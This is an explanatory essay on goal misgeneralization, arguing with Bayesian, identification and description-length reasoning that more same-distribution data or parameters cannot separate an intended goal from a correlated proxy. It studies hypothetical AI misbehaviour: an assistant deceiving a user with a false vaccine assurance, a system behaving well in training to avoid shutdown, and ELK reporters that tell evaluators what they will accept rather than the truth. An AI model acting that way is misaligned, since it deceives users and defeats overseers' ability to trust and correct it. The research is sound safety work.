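# Why more data and parameters need not narrow the goals consistent with training

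## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though its training rewarded the intended one. It can happen because training covers only some situations, and in those situations two different goals may call for the same actions. Using more data or a larger network need not solve the problem. More data of the same kind, and more capacity to fit it, improve performance in training, but they don't rule out either goal if both call for the same actions throughout training.

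Suppose engineers train a robot to tidy offices using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a numerical reward strengthens those that lead to success. The robot gets a reward when it drops an item into the recycling bin. It practises in thousands of rooms with different furniture and lighting, but the recycling bin is always blue. By the end of training it hardly ever fails. A customer then uses it in a building where the recycling bins are green and the blue bins hold confidential paper for shredding. The robot still steers round the chairs, but it drops an empty drinks can into a blue bin.

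The intended goal, the one the designers want the system to pursue, is to get items into the recycling bin. "Put items in the blue bin" is a proxy goal, or proxy: a different goal that requires the same or nearly the same behaviour in training. The practice rooms are drawn from the training distribution, which determines what kinds of room occur and how often. An office with a green recycling bin and a blue shredding bin is a distinguishing case, because the two goals require different behaviour there. The training distribution contains no such rooms, so the blue-bin goal is a perfectly correlated proxy. If one practice room in a thousand had held a green recycling bin, the proxy would have been imperfectly correlated. The move from the practice rooms to the customer's building is a distribution shift, meaning that the cases that occur, or how often they occur, change between training and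 use.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give these notions a mathematical form. Let $R$ be the intended goal and $\tilde{R}$ the proxy, and let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, can expect under goal $R$ in situation $\theta$. The situation is non-distinguishing if

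$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. The condition runs in one direction only. Imagine a practice room with two recycling bins, one blue and one green, equally close. A robot with the intended goal may use either, and a robot with the proxy will use only the blue one, but the second robot loses no reward by it. The room offers no training signal against the proxy, even though the goals differ. Goal misgeneralization becomes a particular danger, on this account, when distinguishing cases are very rare in training and very common in use.

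### Where the term comes from

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) traces informal discussion of the problem back to 2016 and credits two works from 2019 with perhaps the first explicit distinction between a failure of goals and a failure of capabilities. The paper gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem, including an agent in the video game CoinRun that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. It originally used the term "objective robustness failure", which Langosco, Koch and colleagues changed to "goal misgeneralization" when Rohin Shah of DeepMind proposed that name.

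Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) published a broader definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*. The paper treats training as a search through a family of functions for one that scores well on the training data. Two functions may both score well on that data and still differ on later cases. Which one training finds depends on chance, such as the network's random starting values, and on inductive biases, meaning a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some functions over others.

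That describes any failure to generalize. Shah and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization only if two further conditions hold in the new setting. First, the system must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires. They provisionally count a system as capable if a little tuning would get it to do the task. Second, its behaviour must fit some other goal but not the intended one. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the network need not contain any representation of a goal. It covers every kind of learning system.

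An experiment in the same paper shows the difference between losing a capability and using it to pursue the wrong goal. An agent in a simulated landscape had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training a partner bot often led the way. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of capability. When they paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it still moved capably around the obstacles, but it followed the bot and collected so many penalties that it did far worse than an agent acting at random. The agent could observe the penalties, so it had the information it needed to change its behaviour.

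In goal misgeneralization, the feedback given in training is correct but fits several goals, so Shah and colleagues call it underspecified. In specification gaming, by contrast, the designers reward the wrong behavior and get it. Real cases can be hard to classify. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, although its developers wanted it to be harmless as well as helpful. It may have learned to give informative answers from innocuous questions, where doing so matched the intended goal. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may simply have rewarded answers of this sort.

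Current usage still distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification. In the glossary of Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, goal misgeneralization means that a system learns "a goal consistent with its training data" but generalizes wrongly to new data, while goal misspecification means that the stated objective itself fails to capture what the developer intended. Writers differ on how closely the learned and intended goals must agree in training. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes learned goals that correlate perfectly with the intended ones during training. Langosco and colleagues require only a correlation that later breaks down, and one of their experiments uses an imperfectly correlated proxy. The difference matters for scaling because a larger sample can at least contain evidence against an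 imperfect proxy.

### Three things called scaling

Engineers could scale up the robot's training by drawing more cases from the same training distribution, such as another million rooms, all with blue recycling bins. They could also give the network more parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets and that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. Or they could widen the range of cases by adding rooms with green or grey bins. The claim covers the first two changes but not the third, because a wider range of cases can include distinguishing cases.

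In practice these changes tend to happen together. A developer who doubles a collection of web text will probably also add new kinds of document, and those new kinds may cause an improvement that seems to come from quantity. Shah and colleagues also combine the changes in their list of possible remedies, which includes larger models, more data and more computing power alongside domain randomization, a technique that deliberately varies the training environment.

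In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent in a simple grid world earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were nearly always present during the first 25 steps of an episode, so a policy of always preferring shields did almost as well as the intended policy of preferring them only under threat. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields at the expense of apples in longer episodes, even after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not, and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. Shah and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater diversity in training, since the longer episodes included stretches without monsters.

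Variety alone is not enough, though. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on game levels whose layouts were continually varied by a program, and the agents still learned proxies. The researchers concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed". Similarly, training the office robot on ten thousand new carpets would teach it nothing about bins.

### What the claim says

Adding parameters, or more data from the training distribution, tends to lower a system's error on that distribution. But if the intended goal and a proxy call for the same behaviour everywhere in the distribution, they fit the training data equally well, and adding more data or parameters doesn't change that. Something other than the training data must then determine what the system does in cases where the two goals call for different behaviour.

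A robot that follows the blue-bin rule and a robot that seeks out recycling bins earn the same reward in each practice room, so they earn the same total however many rooms are added to the training data. Extra rooms penalize robots that bump into chairs or miss the bin, which selects for competence, but both goals need competence. Extra parameters let the network compute more functions and handle harder rooms. But if the smaller network could compute the blue-bin rule, the larger one ordinarily can too, and the rule still scores as well in training.

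The same problem occurs in systems that nobody would describe as having goals. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the training distribution but isn't used in training. If the procedure selects only for this performance, its choice among those predictors is arbitrary. The team tested systems for images, language and medical records, varying only details that should make no difference, such as the random seed. In every application, they found predictors that did equally well on ordinary tests but behaved differently on tests designed to probe them. Holding back more data for testing would not have exposed the problem, because that data would have come from the same distribution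 as the training data.

The claim allows that the robot may learn the intended goal instead of the proxy. The design of the network, earlier training on other data, or simplicity bias (the tendency of a learning method to settle on simpler functions among those that fit) may favour the intended goal. A larger network may have different biases from a smaller one, so adding parameters could well change which goal the robot learns. The practice rooms do not determine whether that change would be towards the intended goal or the proxy.

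When a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the intended goal, the two only nearly tie in training. If one room in a thousand has a green recycling bin, the blue-bin robot fails in about one room in a thousand. A million practice rooms would contain roughly a thousand corrections. A training process that gets close enough to perfection will have to take account of them, but this conclusion depends heavily on how close it gets.

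### Why falling loss raises hopes

People who expect scale to help have a remarkable regularity on their side. Loss is a measure of prediction error, the quantity that training reduces, and it falls smoothly as models grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic formula, here with $b$ for the exponent:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-b}.$$

$C$ may be model size, data or computing power, $L_{\infty}$ is a floor that the loss approaches, and $A$ and $b$ are positive constants. Because $b$ is small, the loss falls slowly as $C$ grows. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), doubling a language model's parameters lowers its loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes some ten thousand times as many parameters. The pattern holds over many orders of magnitude, so researchers can use it to forecast the loss of larger models. In *Universal scaling law* (2026), a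 curve fitted to much smaller models and to three early checkpoints of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model predicted that model's final loss to within 0.3%.

Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of held-out data has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pachocki (2026) attributes the intelligence of modern AI mainly to training better predictors on a very large amount of data in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. If loss tracks so much of what models can do, it is natural to hope that it also tracks whether they pursue the right goal.

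The formula does not support that further step. *From Approximation to Emergence* divides the loss above the floor into a part due to limited capacity, which more parameters reduce, and a part due to limited data. The blue-bin rule adds to neither part, because it gives the right answer in every room included in the average loss.

Developers build language assistants in two stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict a large general corpus, and post-training then shapes how it behaves, using reinforcement learning to teach it to be helpful and honest, among other things. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on post-training. A low pretraining loss is therefore compatible with more than one result of post-training.

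### Understanding a goal and pursuing it

A better argument for scale is that it can give a model concepts it would otherwise lack. A small network trained only in the practice rooms may be unable to represent a recycling bin except as a blue container. A large model that has also learned from human writing can explain what recycling is for and that the bins come in many colours. A system cannot aim at something it cannot represent, so greater understanding removes an obstacle and may make the intended goal easier to learn. However, the system will not necessarily act on that goal, since a model that can represent recycling bins can also represent blue bins.

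Shah and colleagues illustrate the gap with an imaginary assistant that arranges Alice's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, Alice met her friends in restaurants, so the goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice prefers" led to the same actions. Once the pandemic begins, the assistant has enough information to tell that she would prefer a video call, but it still tries to book a restaurant and persuades her with a false assurance about vaccines.

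In this story, better knowledge of Alice makes the assistant more effective at the wrong task. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the point more generally, about a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then rating them. If the ratings are biased, better predictions let the system plan more competently towards the wrong goal. A system's understanding can even make an undesired goal fit training as well as the intended one. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that has an undesired goal and knows that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly, so throughout training it would act exactly as a system with the intended goal would.

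Unlike these thought experiments, an example from Shah and colleagues involves an actual model, Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of exactly two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user had told it. It could do the sum, and the prompt included an instruction to answer once it had all the values. A large model had still learned a proxy, "ask at least one question first", from examples that fit both the proxy and the intended goal. But Gopher is now an old model, and a result from one model can't show how this behavior changes with size.

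*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* argues that such examples are weak evidence about realistic settings, because they show that the failure can occur when test data differ greatly from training data. It adds that nobody can yet demonstrate conclusively that a system has learned a goal that merely correlated with the intended one. It also argues that a badly misgeneralized goal will often make a system perform poorly, so developers are unlikely to deploy it. That seems right for a robot that fails in the first office it enters, but it is less reassuring when the cases that distinguish the two goals appear only after months of use.

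Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they built many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so the examples give little information about how likely it is in practice. The future work they suggest includes a study of how goal misgeneralization changes with scale.

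## Theory: goals that always agree in training

When every recycling bin in training is blue, Bayes' theorem shows exactly why more practice rooms cannot break the tie between the robot's two goals. Treat each goal as a hypothesis about which bin earns the reward. Under $H_R$ it is the recycling bin, as the designers intend, and under $H_P$ it is the blue bin. Let $x_i$ describe the $i$-th practice room, and let $y_i$ be its label, the bin that earned the reward there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* sets out a form of the theorem that compares two hypotheses directly. For $n$ independent labels, together called $D_n$, it gives

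$$\frac{P(H_P\mid D_n)}{P(H_R\mid D_n)}=\frac{P(H_P)}{P(H_R)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,H_P)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,H_R)}.$$

The fraction on the left is the posterior odds, or how many times as probable the proxy is as the intended goal after $n$ rooms. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the same ratio before any rooms. Each factor in the product is a likelihood ratio, the probability of one label under the proxy divided by its probability under the intended goal. The rooms affect the odds only through these likelihood ratios.

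A perfectly correlated proxy gives every training label the same probability as the intended goal does. Each likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds however many rooms are used in training. This holds even if the labels are noisy. If a faulty sensor credits the wrong bin one time in ten, each ratio is either 0.9/0.9 or 0.1/0.1, and both equal 1. The argument assumes that the choice of rooms is equally likely under both hypotheses, which is reasonable if a program generates them at random.

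Data can settle which hypothesis is true when the hypotheses predict different results. For example, suppose a bent coin comes up heads 72 times in 100 tosses, and the rival hypotheses are that it lands heads half the time or three-quarters of the time. The likelihood ratio for the fair coin against the biased one is about 0.000056, so someone who began by thinking the fair coin 100 times more probable should now think it about 178 times less probable. The encyclopedia describes a general theorem that, as evidence accumulates, the likelihood ratio of a false hypothesis to the true one very probably approaches zero. But the theorem covers only rivals that the evidence can distinguish. If the question were whether the coin's bias came from a bent edge or a heavy face, and either would produce heads three-quarters of the time, even a million tosses would not show which was the cause.

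More practice rooms are still useful, because they can rule out other goals. Suppose the intended goal starts with a probability of 2% and the proxy with 1%, and the remaining 97% belongs to rules such as "use the nearest bin", which fail in some practice rooms. Once the rooms have ruled out all of those rules, the intended goal has a probability of two-thirds and the proxy one-third. Both are far more probable than before, but the odds between them are still two to one. A designer who watches the robot succeed is right to become more confident that it has learned the intended goal, but only up to two-thirds. Poirier (1998) summarizes the general situation in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* as "no Bayesian free lunch". A Bayesian can always calculate an answer, but for some quantities the data don't change it. Here that quantity is the probability of the intended goal, given that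 one of the two goals is correct.

### Sampling uncertainty and ambiguity

Econometricians have long distinguished statistical problems from identification problems. Manski (2022) recounts in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that Koopmans drew the distinction in 1949 by imagining an investigator who knows the full probability distribution behind the observations, which no finite sample can supply. A problem is statistical if this investigator could solve it but a real one can't, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Identification problems are those that even the imaginary investigator can't solve. Manski writes that more data of the same kind cannot solve them, and that only stronger assumptions or different kinds of data can help.

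The robot's designers face both sampling uncertainty and ambiguity. If the robot succeeds in 95% of rooms, a trial of 400 rooms measures that rate with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, and a trial of 40,000 rooms reduces this sampling uncertainty to about 0.11 points. Whether the robot will use a green recycling bin would remain ambiguous even after infinitely many rooms with blue bins. Manski's two remedies correspond to a known bias in the learning method, which acts as an assumption, and to practice rooms with green bins.

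Observing everything an agent does in training may not be enough to predict what it does later, even when its goal is known. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a small example. A medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B, to maximize a health outcome that also depends on blood pressure. It has learned exactly how often each treatment occurs with each combination of blood pressure and outcome, but two different causal models produce these same frequencies. If all patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at the improved value, treatment B succeeds in 80% of patients and A in 20% under the first model, while A succeeds in 80% and B in 40% under the second. Someone who had observed every training case could not say which treatment the system would then choose, because they would not know which model it had learned.

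Bellot and colleagues also prove when an observer can rule out a choice in spite of this. In the example, treatment A is out if

$$P_B(\text{improved pressure, success})+P_A(\text{improved pressure, failure})>1,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the training frequencies under each treatment. Those frequencies are 0.2 and 0.4, which add up to only 0.6, partly because just 40% of the patients had the improved pressure. If more than two-thirds had had it, with the same success rates among them, the sum would have passed 1. Ambiguity therefore comes in degrees, and what reduces it is training that covers the conditions of later use.

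Tests of a finished system have the same limit. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that when two hypotheses about a model predict the same behaviour wherever an evaluator looks but different behaviour elsewhere, no behavioural test limited to where the evaluator looks can show which is true. The paper does not claim that distinguishing them is always impossible, since an inductive bias might determine what the model does outside the tests.

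### What extra parameters can change

Let $\mathcal{F}_N$ be the set of functions that a network with $N$ parameters can compute, and let $C_N(D)$ contain the functions in it that fit the training data $D$. A wider network can usually imitate a narrower one by setting its additional weights to zero, and in that case

$$\mathcal{F}_N\subseteq\mathcal{F}_{N'}\quad\text{implies}\quad C_N(D)\subseteq C_{N'}(D)\qquad (N<N').$$

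Enlarging the network can add candidates that fit the training data, including the intended goal if the smaller network could not represent it, but it cannot remove any. D'Amour and colleagues found rival candidates in practice by varying details like the random seed, and *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a method for training them deliberately.

So if capacity helps to decide between two goals that the network can already represent, it must do so by changing how strongly training favours each of them. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) make this idea precise in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* Set all the parameters of an untrained network at random, and it will compute some function. The probability that it computes $f$ is the prior $P(f)$. Now keep only the random settings that give the right label in every training case. For any $f$ that fits the data,

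$$P(f\mid D)=\frac{P(f)}{P(D)},$$

where $P(D)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Because $P(D)$ is the same for all of them, it cancels when two are compared, and the ratio between the blue-bin function and the intended one is simply the ratio of their priors. The amount of data does not appear in that ratio. The size of the network does matter, since a different network turns random parameters into functions in a different way.

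Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss, rather than by setting parameters at random until something fits. More data might change the path SGD takes, and so which of two tied functions it reaches, even though the data doesn't favor either one. To compare SGD with the Bayesian picture, Mingard and colleagues typically trained between ten thousand and a million networks per experiment on small two-class problems, including handwritten digits and film reviews, and counted how often each function appeared. The counts closely matched the estimated Bayesian probabilities, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as the batch size. The fixed odds are therefore exact for an ideal Bayesian learner, a fair approximation for networks like these, and an extrapolation for much larger systems.

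### A theorem about ambiguous training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) extend the argument from labels to agents in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the environment as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what, including the agent's decisions and its reward. The developers can train the agent on a set $\mathcal{S}$ of distributions over this environment, usually a small part of what it might meet in use. Let $V^{R}(\pi;\sigma)$ again be the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under goal $R$, this time in distribution $\sigma$. Training is ambiguous between the training objective $R$ and another objective $\tilde{R}$ if

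$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\sigma)=\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\sigma)\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in\mathcal{S},$$

that is, if the same policies are best for both objectives throughout training. The objectives diverge substantially if in some distribution every policy that is best for $\tilde{R}$ does very badly by $R$.

Lemma 1 of the paper concerns a training strategy that may output any agent whose policies are optimal for $R$ on all of $\mathcal{S}$. If training is ambiguous between $R$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde{R}$, this strategy may output an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that pursues $\tilde{R}$ perfectly in every distribution. Its policies on $\mathcal{S}$ are optimal for $\tilde{R}$, so by ambiguity they are also optimal for $R$, and the strategy may therefore output this agent. In the distribution where the objectives diverge, the agent still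 pursues $\tilde{R}$ and performs very badly on $R$.

The proof uses only half of the definition, that the best policies for $\tilde{R}$ are also best for $R$, so it would work equally well with the one-way condition of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Ambiguity is easier to satisfy than equality of likelihoods because it concerns only the best policies. Suppose one objective deducts one point for a spilled drink and another deducts five. Someone who saw the deductions could tell the objectives apart after a single spill. But a robot that never spills anything gets full marks under both, so training cannot improve its score under either.

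Much of the lemma's conclusion is already in its premise. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may output either. If the developers cannot rule out any agent that gets full marks, all that remains to prove is that one such agent has the wrong goal. The premise is still weaker than the word "indifferent" suggests, because it does not require the agents to be equally probable.

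### Reporting beliefs and predicting evaluators

Friedl and colleagues developed this lemma for two particular goals, reporting what one believes and saying what an evaluator will accept. The contrast comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes an imaginary security system called the SmartVault. An AI guards a diamond by choosing complicated sequences of actions and predicting what the camera will show after each. After some sequences, the camera might still show a perfect picture of the diamond even though a thief has taken it. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can check its answers only in simple situations, where people can tell from the video what happened.

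Two reporters would have identical loss in the simple situations. The direct translator puts the prediction model's information about the room into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the same video and gives that as its answer. People judge the simple situations correctly, so both reporters give the same answers there. If a thief fools the camera in a way no human viewer could detect, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

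Adding cases in which the viewer is wrong and somebody else knows the truth can rule out one proxy but leave a better one in its place. Christiano and colleagues imagine a human operator who tampers with the camera and then labels the video. Of a hundred software flaws that a person might think of, the operator exploits one that the viewer doesn't check. A reporter that simulates this viewer gets the case wrong, so training on the case penalizes it. A reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, gets it right but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. After working through several such schemes, Christiano and colleagues conclude that data alone is not enough in the worst case, and that training also needs an inductive bias or a regularizer, an added penalty that favors one kind of solution.

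Friedl and colleagues define the two goals formally. An answer is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. An honest answer can therefore be false. For example, a football referee who trusts a linesman with a 99% record decides honestly even when the linesman is wrong. However, they prove that for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the true ones. This seems to offer a way to train honesty, because developers can reward true answers wherever they can check them.

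The problem arises because training relies on an evaluator's judgment. For example, an agent might learn to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every training label is right, the labels fit both "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would decide". The two rules give different answers when code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to see. The paper's main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes on the training distributions but makes some elsewhere. In that case, a training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

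The paper's abstract states the result more broadly than the formal theorem, claiming that no training strategy based on feedback that "depends only on agent behaviour" is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback. The theorem also requires the condition about indifference. It would not apply to developers who had good grounds to believe that their method favours honest agents, because they would not meet that condition.

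Errors in the feedback can make the proxy fit training better than the intended goal does. A companion theorem shows that if the engineer makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, then under some technical conditions every agent that is optimal in training is dishonest. For example, the engineer might always approve code with a certain kind of memory error. An honest agent loses reward in each such case, and more data from the same engineer adds more of them.

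### From possible to likely

These theorems show that a wrong goal can survive training, but not how probable that is. Christiano and colleagues say they want methods that work in the worst case, so any coherent way for a method to fail counts against it, however improbable. Readers can easily infer a stronger claim from this. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, which explains their work to a general audience, describes an AI with no reason to prefer the truth over what the questioner believes, and suggests that it may "just flip a coin".

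The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disputes this reasoning as it is used to argue that future AI systems will probably scheme against their developers, because more of the possible goals that earn high reward belong to schemers than to benign systems. The essay applies the same reasoning to a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and roughly $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit the 992 examples. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to almost all the other sums. If training picked one at random, the network would have learned nothing useful, but it could add pairs of numbers it had not seen. Counting also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more bad functions, but wider networks usually generalize better.

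Networks can represent the bad functions, so a lack of capacity can't be why training avoids them. In an experiment the essay cites, Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out cases. These networks had near-perfect accuracy on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training on the same task produced a network that scored 98.5%. The bad solutions were nearby, but SGD did not end up at them. The bias toward some functions over others can be large. Mingard and colleagues found that, among functions that fit the training data perfectly, the Bayesian probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and a tiny fraction of simple functions with low error accounted for most of what SGD found.

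This objection shows that two goals can both fit the training data without being equally likely. If the prior odds favour the intended goal by a trillion to one, the tie in training is harmless. But the likelihood-ratio argument doesn't depend on even odds. It shows that more data from the same distribution leaves the odds unchanged, and the objection implies this too, because it attributes good generalization to the bias of the learning method. Mingard and colleagues say that, for a fixed training set, all the variation in probability among the functions that fit it comes from the prior.

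The evidence for a helpful bias also comes mostly from tests that a perfectly correlated proxy would pass. A network that memorized 992 sums fails on new sums, but the blue-bin robot succeeds in every new practice room. Even a strong bias against memorizing therefore does not favor a robot with the intended goal over this one, and a bias towards simple functions helps only if the intended goal is simpler than the proxy. The essay does mention one broader finding, by John Miller and colleagues, that performance in training predicts performance on test sets that look fairly different. This gives some reason for optimism about distribution shift in general, but even if the relation holds well overall, a model can still fail when a shift breaks one particular proxy.

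The essay also argues that there may be no fact about which goal a system has. It discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's old puzzle about frogs. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots eat equally well wherever the dots are flies, so natural selection cannot favour one over the other. The essay holds that this doesn't matter, because selection and SGD only have to produce systems that behave correctly in the situations they are likely to encounter. That is a good reason not to imagine a hidden goal inside every network. However, Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, and the ambiguity proofs require only two policies that agree in training and differ later. The essay's argument is reassuring as long as training covers the situations that the system will meet in use. In the customer's building, where the recycling bins are green, the two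 robots put the can in different places whether or not either of them has a goal.

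## Theory: proxies that sometimes fail in training

If one practice room in a thousand has a green recycling bin, the blue-bin rule is an imperfect proxy, and more rooms from the same distribution can count against it. How many are needed depends on whether the training sample includes any rooms with green bins, and on whether fitting those rooms improves training performance enough to change what the method learns.

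If distinguishing cases make up a share $a$ of the training distribution, the chance that $n$ independent cases include none of them is

$$(1-a)^n.$$

For $a$ = 0.1%, that chance is about 37% with 1,000 rooms, 5% with 3,000 and under 0.01% with 10,000. As a rule of thumb, $3/a$ cases give a 95% chance of at least one. So a designer who trains the robot in 1,000 rooms has a better than one-in-three chance of giving it no evidence against the blue-bin rule. A test in 1,000 fresh rooms has the same chance of missing the fault.

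Neural networks usually output probabilities, so a single green recycling bin need not refute a proxy as it would refute a rule that allowed no exceptions. A network can give the blue bin a probability of 99.9%, and one green recycling bin in a thousand rooms matches that prediction. Ten exceptions in 10,000 rooms may leave the proxy in place, with the exceptions treated as noise.

### The crossover

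Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, calculate when fitting the exceptions becomes worthwhile. They treat learning as compression. Imagine that Ann and Ben both have pictures of $N$ practice rooms, but only Ann knows which bin earned the reward in each. She wants to send Ben these labels in as few bits as possible. She can first send a rule $p$, which gives each bin a probability, and then whatever Ben needs to recover the actual labels. The total length is

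$$J(p)=L(p)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i).$$

The first term, $L(p)$, is the rule's description length, the number of bits needed to specify it. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the labels once Ben has the rule. A label takes no bits if the rule gave it a probability of 1, one bit if the probability was 1/2, and 6.6 bits if it was 1/100. Under the minimum description length principle, the best rule has the smallest total.

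On average over possible samples, the total is

$$L(p)+N\,[H+d(p)].$$

$H$ is the randomness in the labels that no rule can remove. It is the same for every rule, so it drops out of any comparison. The excess cost $d(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that come from using $p$ instead of the true probabilities. Apart from $H$, each rule's total is a straight line that starts at $L(p)$ and rises by $d(p)$ with each case. If "recycling bin" takes more bits to specify than "blue bin", the line for the intended rule $R$ starts higher than the line for the proxy $P$. But it rises more slowly, because the intended rule fits the exceptions. The two lines meet at

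$$N^*=\frac{L(R)-L(P)}{d(P)-d(R)},$$

which is the number of extra bits in the intended rule divided by the number of bits it saves per case. Below $N^*$ the proxy gives the shorter total, and above it the intended rule does.

This is Bayes' theorem in another form, if a rule of $L$ bits has a prior probability proportional to $2^{-L}$. A proxy that is 2,000 bits shorter than the intended rule then starts with odds of $2^{2000}$ to 1 in its favour, or about $10^{602}$ to 1. Mingard and colleagues also found that the probabilities of different functions differed by hundreds of orders of magnitude on small problems. Cases that distinguish the two rules reduce the odds, which on average become even at $N^*$.

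For a worked example, suppose that the intended rule is perfect and needs 2,000 bits more than the proxy. The proxy fails in 1% of cases and is calibrated, so it gives the blue bin a probability of 99%. Its excess cost per case is

$$-0.01\log_2 0.01-0.99\log_2 0.99\approx 0.081\text{ bits}.$$

Dividing 2,000 by 0.081 puts the crossover at about 25,000 cases. The same calculation for rarer failures gives:

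| Share of cases in which the proxy fails | Bits wasted per case | Crossover $N^*$ | Distinguishing cases by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 | about 25,000 | about 250 |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 | about 175,000 | about 175 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | about 1.4 million | about 136 |
| 0 | 0 | none | none |

If the proxy fails in 0.1% of rooms, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly include an exception, but the proxy still takes fewer bits in total until the sample is more than 17 times as large. If the proxy never fails, it always takes fewer bits. When failures are rarer, the proxy keeps this advantage over many more cases but loses it after somewhat fewer failures, because each failure takes more bits to encode when the proxy gave it a lower probability.

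Noisy labels delay the crossover. Suppose a faulty sensor credits the wrong bin one time in ten. The intended rule then mispredicts 10% of the labels, and a proxy that fails in 1% of rooms mispredicts 10.8%. The intended rule saves only 0.025 bits per case over the proxy, so the crossover moves from about 25,000 cases to about 80,000.

The 2,000 bits are an assumption for this example. The calculation shows how the quantities depend on each other, but it can't predict how many rooms a real robot would need.

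### When more data favours a less robust rule

The intended rule does not always fit the training data best. Marty and colleagues also consider training data that come from several environments, such as different hospitals, each with its own correlations. If the input $x$ contains clues to the environment $e$, the best-fitting predictor is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{e}p(y\mid x,e)\,p(e\mid x).$$

A proxy rule can estimate which environment a case comes from and apply the correlations that hold there. This rule may take many bits to specify because it has to include the clues to each environment. With little data, its gain in accuracy is too small to offset the extra bits, so the intended rule gives the shorter total description. With enough data, the gain outweighs the extra bits, and the learner switches from the intended rule to this one, which may fail in a new environment.

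Hospital X-rays provide a real example of such clues. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The team scored each network by how often it ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without, so guessing would score 0.5. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. Networks could do this because they identified the hospital correctly in over 99.9% of images from each institution. A network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

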